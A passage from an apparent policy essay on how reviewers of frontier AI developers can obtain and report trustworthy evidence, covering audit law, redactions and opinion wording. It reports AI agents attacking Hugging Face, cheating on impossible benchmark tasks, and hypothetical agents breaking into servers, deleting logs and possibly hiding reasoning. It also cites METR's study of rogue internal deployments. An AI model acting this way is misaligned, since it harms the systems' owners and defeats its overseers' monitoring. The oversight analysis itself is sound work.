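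These rules are too new for a reviewer to judge from experience how likely the Commission is to discover a false answer. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement was due to begin that month for new models, but only in August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025.

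The act also punishes companies that mislead notified bodies, which are private reviewers that governments authorise to check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. *Chapter XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the act's penalties, lists a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving these bodies misleading information. This penalty is the nearest AI equivalent of Rule 13b2-2, but it does not cover misleading organisations such as METR that test general-purpose models by private agreement.

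### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside safety audits of the most advanced AI models. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes independent verification as the main addition to earlier laws, which rely largely on developers' own documents. The law, SB 315, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

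Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copies or notes. It must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state, but may redact both copies to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. So the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, is the only outsider with a right to the full evidence.

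Illinois law limits that conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The law doesn't require auditors to be randomly assigned or their work to be rechecked. The Gujarat researchers added both measures to a system that already had penalties for dishonest auditors.

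The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. Like PwC's assessments of Facebook, it could find full compliance with a plan that overlooks the main danger. But the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the methods and information used, which should help readers judge how thorough the audit was.

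The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has no separate offence of misleading the auditor, but that wording seems broad enough to cover an answer to an auditor's question. An answer given in good faith is exempt if it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who never checked might not be exempt. Withholding a file is less clearly punishable. The developer would breach the auditor's right of access, but the list of fines does not mention that right. The state would probably have to argue that the developer had failed to obtain the kind of audit the law requires.

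The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.01% of that. Several false statements might count as several violations, but the total would still be small compared with the EU's maximum. The fines alone should do little to raise a reviewer's trust in evidence if falsifying it would be worth tens of millions of dollars.

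### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither requires an outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Officials in those states will mostly read documents that the developer wrote and that it redacted where it claims confidentiality.

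| Law | What developers must supply, and to whom | Who can see unredacted material | Maximum penalty for false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers and model access, when the European Commission asks | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety documents to the public, incident reports to the state, and evidence to a yearly auditor from 2028 | The auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
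| California SB 53 | Safety documents to the public, incident reports to the state | No outside auditor | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety documents to the public, incident reports to the state | No outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. If so, the Illinois audits could help reviewers everywhere, though outsiders will read only the redacted reports.

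Two California bills from 2025 concern reviewers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would give the developer a defence against some lawsuits. This gives developers more to gain by misleading the certifier, so a developer should lose the defence if the evidence behind the certificate turns out to be false.

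In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later, but no fine.

### Employees who know what is missing

A penalty deters deception only if someone may discover it, and omissions are hard to discover from outside. The developer's employees can help because they know which records exist. A reviewer who does not know about Larch's other 340 transcripts cannot ask for them, but the engineer who sent the 60 could tell the reviewer that they exist.

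Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, gave internal documents to the *Financial Times*, whose reports in 2019 led to KPMG's investigation. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had exposed more of them than either auditors or the SEC had.

The more people know about an omission, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. If each person has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the omission has a 14% chance of coming out when three people know about it and a 64% chance when 20 do. But people in the same company rarely decide independently. Some of the 100 or more Cruise employees who knew about the dragging may have assumed that a colleague had already told the regulator.

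Illinois protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. It must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

The Illinois General Assembly lists who may receive a protected report: the state agency in charge, the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues. The outside auditor is not on the list. An engineer who tells the auditor that the incident log is incomplete would have to rely on other laws for protection, although the auditor may be best placed to check the claim. An auditor in Illinois should therefore explain the official channels to staff and ask the developer to promise in writing not to retaliate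 against anyone who speaks to the audit team.

A report from an employee may also be mistaken or come from someone with a grievance. The reviewer can treat it as a reason to request a particular record, as an auditor would. The absence of employee reports is much weaker evidence, since employees may not know about an omission or may fear for their jobs.

### Whether penalties make developers look away

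Penalties for false evidence could discourage people from giving evidence to reviewers. In 2003, some commenters on the SEC's rule warned that customers and suppliers would stop talking freely to auditors if a careless answer could bring a penalty. The SEC replied that it had for many years brought cases over negligently misleading confirmations, and that it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes.

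The objection is more serious for AI, because developers decide how much evidence to create. A company with sales must keep accounts, but a developer can avoid a bad test result by not running the test. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so the 72 hours may never begin if the developer doesn't investigate. A developer there can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

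Reviewers also depend on organisations disclosing more than the law requires. If every inaccurate detail carried a large fine, OpenAI might have told METR less about GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, and Anthropic might have said less about the gap in its classifier.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting separate duties to test, to report the results and to answer truthfully. A developer that skips a required test then breaks the law whether or not the model is dangerous, so it is no longer protected by not knowing. The EU does this in part through Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, in addition to the duty to answer the Commission's questions correctly. Illinois requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but leaves the choice of tests largely to them.

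The Gujarat results are some evidence that stricter checking need not reduce participation when the law requires it. In each of the two years, about 70% of the plants with assigned auditors submitted reports, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results are weaker evidence about reviews that a developer can decline.

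Penalties can also be lighter for people who report their own mistakes. In US aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover deliberate violations. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, or limited legal protection, for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. A similar protection for developers could cover errors they find and correct promptly, but not results they knowingly hid.

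In a voluntary review, the contract can provide some of the missing deterrent. Larch could agree that the reviewer may publish a correction if any of Larch's evidence turns out to be false or incomplete, and that Larch's lawyers may not block it. The executive who signs Larch's answers could agree to be named in the report. Neither term would harm Larch if its evidence is sound, so the reviewer should ask why if Larch refuses both.

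## Handling redactions and limits on access, and wording the conclusion

Even under a good contract, the reviewer usually cannot see or publish everything. Larch may keep its training records closed, for example, or strike a paragraph from the report. The reviewer then has to tell readers how much the gap matters. Auditors do this with a small set of standard opinions, and their rules for choosing between them suit AI reviews fairly well.

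### How auditors report what they could not see

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds the accounts fair gives a clean opinion. If a scope limitation leaves the auditor without enough evidence, the main choices are a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for a particular matter, and a disclaimer, which states that the auditor has no opinion. An auditor who has found that the accounts as a whole are wrong must give an adverse opinion and may not use a disclaimer to avoid it.

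*ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* bases the choice on how much of the accounts an undetected error could affect. Suppose management won't let the auditor count the stock in a warehouse. If the stock makes up $4 million of the company's $50 million in assets, an error there would matter but leave most of the accounts unaffected, so the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the stock makes up $35 million, the possible error is "pervasive", and a qualification would understate the problem. The auditor then has to withdraw from the audit or, if that isn't possible, disclaim an opinion.

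Before doing either, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If another test provides it, the auditor doesn't need to modify the opinion. Wijk and colleagues did something similar at OpenAI when they asked for more transcripts and offered to continue without them if they could state the limits clearly.

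PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), the American standard, gives more weight to who caused the restriction. When the client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. A manager who locks the warehouse may be hiding something, even though a flood that ruined the stock records would leave the same gap in the evidence.

When an auditor qualifies an opinion because the audit was limited, the exception must refer to the possible effects on the accounts, such as any correction to the stock figure that a count would have shown was needed. The auditor may not write "except for the limitation on our audit", because that describes only the limit on the auditor's work, and readers care about what could be wrong with the accounts. The PCAOB also bans "subject to" as too weak.

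An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole is not allowed to add that one item, such as the cash balance, is correct, or to list the tests carried out. Either could overshadow the disclaimer, because a reader who sees three pages of careful work may forget that it led to no opinion.

A company listed in the United States has strong reasons to avoid a disclaimer from its auditor or the auditor's resignation. The SEC generally does not accept accounts with a disclaimer, and the company must announce a resignation within four business days. But an AI developer in a voluntary review can release its model whatever the reviewer writes, and the public may never learn that a reviewer withdrew.

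### Audits of large online platforms

The EU has already tried these rules on technology companies through its Digital Services Act (DSA). DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess their compliance. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and an auditor who cannot examine something must explain why.

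In *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI Consulting, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter), had to state whether its report covered all of X's obligations, and answered no. It left out any obligation for which there was too little evidence to support any level of assurance. Leaving them out is better than guessing, but readers can overlook an omission more easily than a disclaimer printed beside the obligation with the auditor's reasons.

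Other auditors did use disclaimers. According to KPMG, which compared the first round of reports, the European Commission had opened formal investigations into six platforms and one search engine. These led to two disclaimers on overall compliance, and to disclaimers on particular obligations at every platform under investigation. So a disclaimer doesn't necessarily mean that the company hid its records. Unfortunately, the public still got no audit opinion on some of the matters that probably worried the regulator most. A reviewer of an AI incident could face the same difficulty if a regulator is also investigating the incident.

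Auditors under the DSA reach a separate conclusion on each obligation. Financial auditors who have disclaimed an overall opinion may not do this. Separate conclusions suit AI better, since a reviewer may know a great deal about what a model did but nothing about how the developer trained it. However, they make the overall opinion less useful, because one failed obligation is enough to make it negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 companies received "negative" reports in the first year, a label that hardly distinguishes a company with one failure from a company with ten.

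A positive conclusion may not mean much either. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined nineteen of the audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. Some platforms also set the benchmarks for their own compliance, much as Facebook described the privacy controls that PwC then tested.

In the second round of DSA audits, only AliExpress and X changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). FTI's first report on X had been relatively critical. This doesn't prove that X dropped FTI for its criticism, but other auditors may suspect it did and word their own reports with that in mind.

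The DSA handles redactions well. A platform may remove confidential or dangerous material from the published report, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for each removal. The regulators have no stake in the platform and can check whether the removals were fair. Outside reviews of AI developers usually have no independent reader who can make this check.

### The Frontier Risk Report

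METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a questionnaire pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR negotiated its own terms for the pilot, which examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR read its internal models' raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

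METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could leave the pilot at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. The company could therefore read METR's private findings before deciding whether to stay. Suppose six developers join such a pilot, METR finds serious problems at two, and those two leave. The public report could truthfully say that all four participants monitor most of their agents, and readers would not know that only four of the six do. METR discloses that companies could leave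 this way, but readers cannot tell whether any did.

The option also gave each company leverage while it negotiated over redactions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and some later decisions:

- It set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.
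- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out claims one cannot defend is good practice. But if METR examined unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones, the report would make the companies look somewhat better than the evidence did. Avoiding comparisons probably helps the weakest company most, because readers cannot tell which of the four a general criticism fits best.

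METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. One reader of the report objected that an evaluator in this position needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The pilot's terms don't resolve this problem, because a company that disliked the process could leave.

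### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had more control over the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July 2026, it agreed with Wijk and colleagues on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

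The day before, METR had published a list of questions for investigations of this kind, and the first six resemble questions on it. The agreement left out three other topics on that list: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

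OpenAI asked for the seventh question, about the benchmark, which was reasonable given how many of the tasks were impossible. But the reviewers could investigate whether the benchmark had contributed to the attack, but not whether OpenAI's training had. Readers may blame the benchmark too much if the report discusses it at length and leaves out the training.

The reviewers could not run experiments on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and its own researchers could not use it either. So the reviewers could read what the agents had written but could not, for example, give the model a solvable task and see whether it still cheated.

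Under the agreement, Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. This right was broad, because nearly every finding in a report based on private transcripts is non-public. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the reviewers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the reviewers to thirty direct quotations from the chain of thought. Their private report had included more than 100. They paraphrased the rest, put the paraphrases in curly brackets, and used angle brackets where they were unsure what the model had meant. A paraphrase can convey an agent's plan fairly well, but readers need the agent's own words to judge whether it was joking, confused or deceptive.

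### What a redaction statement covers

The reviewers state on the first page of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR calls this a redaction summary statement, and the *Frontier Risk Report* has a similar one.

When OpenAI wanted to cut something, the reviewers tried to agree with it on replacement wording. One replacement is a note that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the reviewers describe it, the reviewers would have had to qualify the statement on the first page. An unqualified statement therefore means the reviewers judged that the unmarked cuts would not have changed their conclusions.

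This statement is useful because without it a reader would have to wonder whether the worst finding was among the cuts. But "our conclusions" means only the answers to the seven agreed questions, so the statement covers less than it may appear to. If OpenAI had cut a paragraph about a weak safeguard, the statement could still have been accurate, because safeguards were out of scope. An insurer might care a great deal about a detail that did not affect the reviewers' answers.

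The statement covers only what the reviewers wrote and OpenAI removed. It does not cover records the reviewers never received, or points they left out because they expected OpenAI to object. It also does not give the number of unmarked cuts. METR says the companies in its pilot removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, but METR did not consider these details important enough to qualify the statement. Readers of that report therefore saw less of the supporting evidence than METR did.

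Reviewers could make a statement about redactions more informative, with little extra work, by publishing the number of cuts and the reason for each, such as trade secrets or security. They could also publish a hash of the unredacted report. A court or regulator that later obtained the full text could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it, then judge whether the cuts were important.

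### Whether a review on these terms is independent

Some readers of the Hugging Face report argued against calling it independent. They mostly praised the reviewers' work but objected to the terms. OpenAI chose the dates, limited the questions and could delete text. It could also have ended the arrangement, withdrawn the free computing or declined to invite the reviewers back. The critics thought OpenAI gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without the usual scrutiny.

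One critic wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has, or lawmakers to require such access after serious incidents. The NTSB investigates plane crashes. It too relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical help, but it can compel companies to produce evidence and it determines the probable cause itself. OpenAI's agreement excluded much of what an investigator would need to determine the cause.

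Wijk and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that bringing in outside researchers early, while OpenAI was still investigating, was very valuable, and that OpenAI had been very forthcoming with answers and data. Concern about discouraging other developers influenced some of their drafting, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The critics' objection to the scope seems stronger than their objection to the redactions. The published report still includes findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as how much of the activity its first selection of transcripts had missed. OpenAI would have had reason to remove these if it were using redactions to hide bad news. But excluding a question from the scope prevents any finding on it, so even an accurate report gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether such an attack could happen again.

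The reviewers' promise to stand by their claims also covers only the claims they made. A report can contain only true statements and still mislead by omission, as Cruise's account of its crash did. Wijk and colleagues reduced that danger by listing the excluded topics, which Cruise did not do.

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company. This could solve part of the problem, because people who work there every day can ask for records as questions come up. But access doesn't guarantee freedom to publish. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices and still needed its permission to print a quotation. Anyone relying on an embedded evaluator should find out whether the developer can veto publication, who decides which systems the evaluator may examine, and whether the evaluator may say publicly that the arrangement has ended and why.

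### Four levels of assurance

These reviews would be easier to compare if each stated how much it depended on the developer's honesty. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

| Level | How far the reviewer relies on the developer's word | What the reviewer could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Heavily, taking most of the developer's statements at face value | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice |
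| 2, moderate | Uses the developer's documents as a guide, but bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas the reviewer did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Very little, with authority to examine any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system itself |
| 4, very high | Assumes that the developer may be trying to deceive | Completely new methods of evasion |

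At level 1, a reviewer typically spends a few weeks testing a system through an API and reads a limited set of internal documents. Brundage and colleagues accept that people in some other fields would not call this an audit. At level 2, the reviewer spends months, repeats some of the developer's own tests, and checks that the model under review is the one customers use. This should catch a developer that shows only its best results. The reviewer still assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

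At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay, and several reviewers monitor the company for years. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and tests that destroy samples of computer chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare level 4 to checking compliance with an arms control treaty. With great uncertainty, they estimate that a level 1 review costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 review $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

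The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit neatly into any one level. The reviewers relied mainly on raw transcripts and tested them for completeness, which resembles level 2, but they had only six days and could not choose their own questions. They also took OpenAI's word that nobody had altered the agents' reasoning, as a level 1 reviewer would. Reviewers in this position could assign a level to each finding, because an average would hide the differences between findings.

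Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. Both standards are more cautious. They require the auditor to withhold assurance, and under ISA 705 a restriction may also affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud, but neither lets an auditor conclude from a refusal alone that the accounts are wrong. The same caution is probably right for AI, at least when the refusal could have an innocent explanation, such as keeping instructions for a biological weapon secret.

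### Wording three conclusions

Suppose AI agents that Larch was testing broke into a customer's servers. The customer's logs show that 1,000 agents connected. A reviewer wants to know how many tried to delete the logs, and whether any copied customer data.

**With 30% of the records.** Larch searches its files for signs of the attack and sends 300 transcripts. In 12 of them, the agent tried to delete logs, and none of the agents copied data. The reviewer cannot scale up the 12, because Larch chose the transcripts. If none of the other 700 agents tried to delete logs, the true share is 1.2%, and if all of them did, it is 71.2%. That range is too wide for a qualified opinion, so the reviewer should disclaim:

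> "At least 12 agents tried to delete logs, but we do not express a conclusion on how common such attempts were, or on whether any agent copied customer data. Larch selected the 300 transcripts we examined, and we have none for the other 700 agents."

A strict financial auditor might object to the last sentence because it adds a finding to a disclaimer. It seems acceptable here because it reports something the reviewer saw and offers no reassurance about the rest, though it should still come after the disclaimer. The reviewer should not write "we found no evidence that customer data was copied". That is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the data is safe.

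The way the transcripts were selected is a bigger problem here than their small number. If the reviewer had drawn the 300 at random from the customer's list and found the same 12 cases, the share would be about 4%, give or take 2 percentage points. Having found no agent that copied data in that random sample, the reviewer could also say with 95% confidence that at most eight of the 1,000 agents did so.

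**With over 95% of the records.** After the reviewer objects, Larch supplies 960 of the 1,000 transcripts. In 38 of them the agent tried to delete logs, and again none of the agents copied data. The true share who tried to delete logs is now between 3.8% and 7.8%, depending on what the 40 missing agents did. A qualified conclusion is enough:

> "We could not obtain transcripts for 40 of the 1,000 agents. Of the other 960, 38 tried to delete logs. If all 40 also did so, the total would be 78."

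The exception describes what the missing transcripts might contain, as the American standard requires. The phrase "subject to limits on our access" would leave readers to work out the possible effect themselves.

The same 960 transcripts do not support a similar conclusion about customer data, because any one of the other 40 agents could have copied all of it. The reviewer can report that none of the 960 agents copied data, but must say that they cannot draw a conclusion about all 1,000. The customer's logs might settle the question if they record every file that left its servers, so the reviewer should ask for them before saying so.

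In a real case, the reviewer may have only an estimate of coverage from a tracing test, and should then use the cautious end of it. Small gaps can also combine. Besides the 40 missing transcripts, some of the others may stop early, and an AI model may have summarised most of the rest. ISA 705 provides for rare cases in which an auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but must still disclaim an opinion because of how they could interact.

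**With the cause out of scope.** Larch supplies the same 960 transcripts but agrees to the review only if the reviewer does not examine how it trained the model or whether its repairs will work. Under AS 3105, an auditor whom a company asks to report only on its balance sheet has a limited assignment, which is not a scope limitation as long as the auditor has full access to the information behind the balance sheet. By the same reasoning, the reviewer's conclusion about deleted logs needs no further qualification. But the reviewer should state the boundary right beside it:

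> "We examined what the agents did. We did not examine why they did it, whether Larch's models have behaved this way elsewhere, or whether Larch's repairs will prevent another attack, and we give no assurance on those matters."

The reviewer should also avoid phrases that imply an answer to an excluded question. "An isolated incident" implies there were no others, and "caused by a faulty test" implies that training played no part. Larch may quote only a sentence or two of the report in its press release, so the contract should require Larch to include the stated limits of the review whenever it quotes the conclusion.

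Sometimes an excluded topic affects an answer that is within scope. Suppose the reviewer has also agreed to report whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules, and finds no such thought in their chains of thought. If Larch had trained the model not to write down thoughts of that kind, their absence would mean very little. Larch's refusal to discuss training then withholds evidence the reviewer needs, and is a true scope limitation:

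> "We found no written reasoning in which an agent acknowledged breaking the rules. We do not express a conclusion on whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules, because Larch did not let us examine whether its training had discouraged the model from writing such thoughts."
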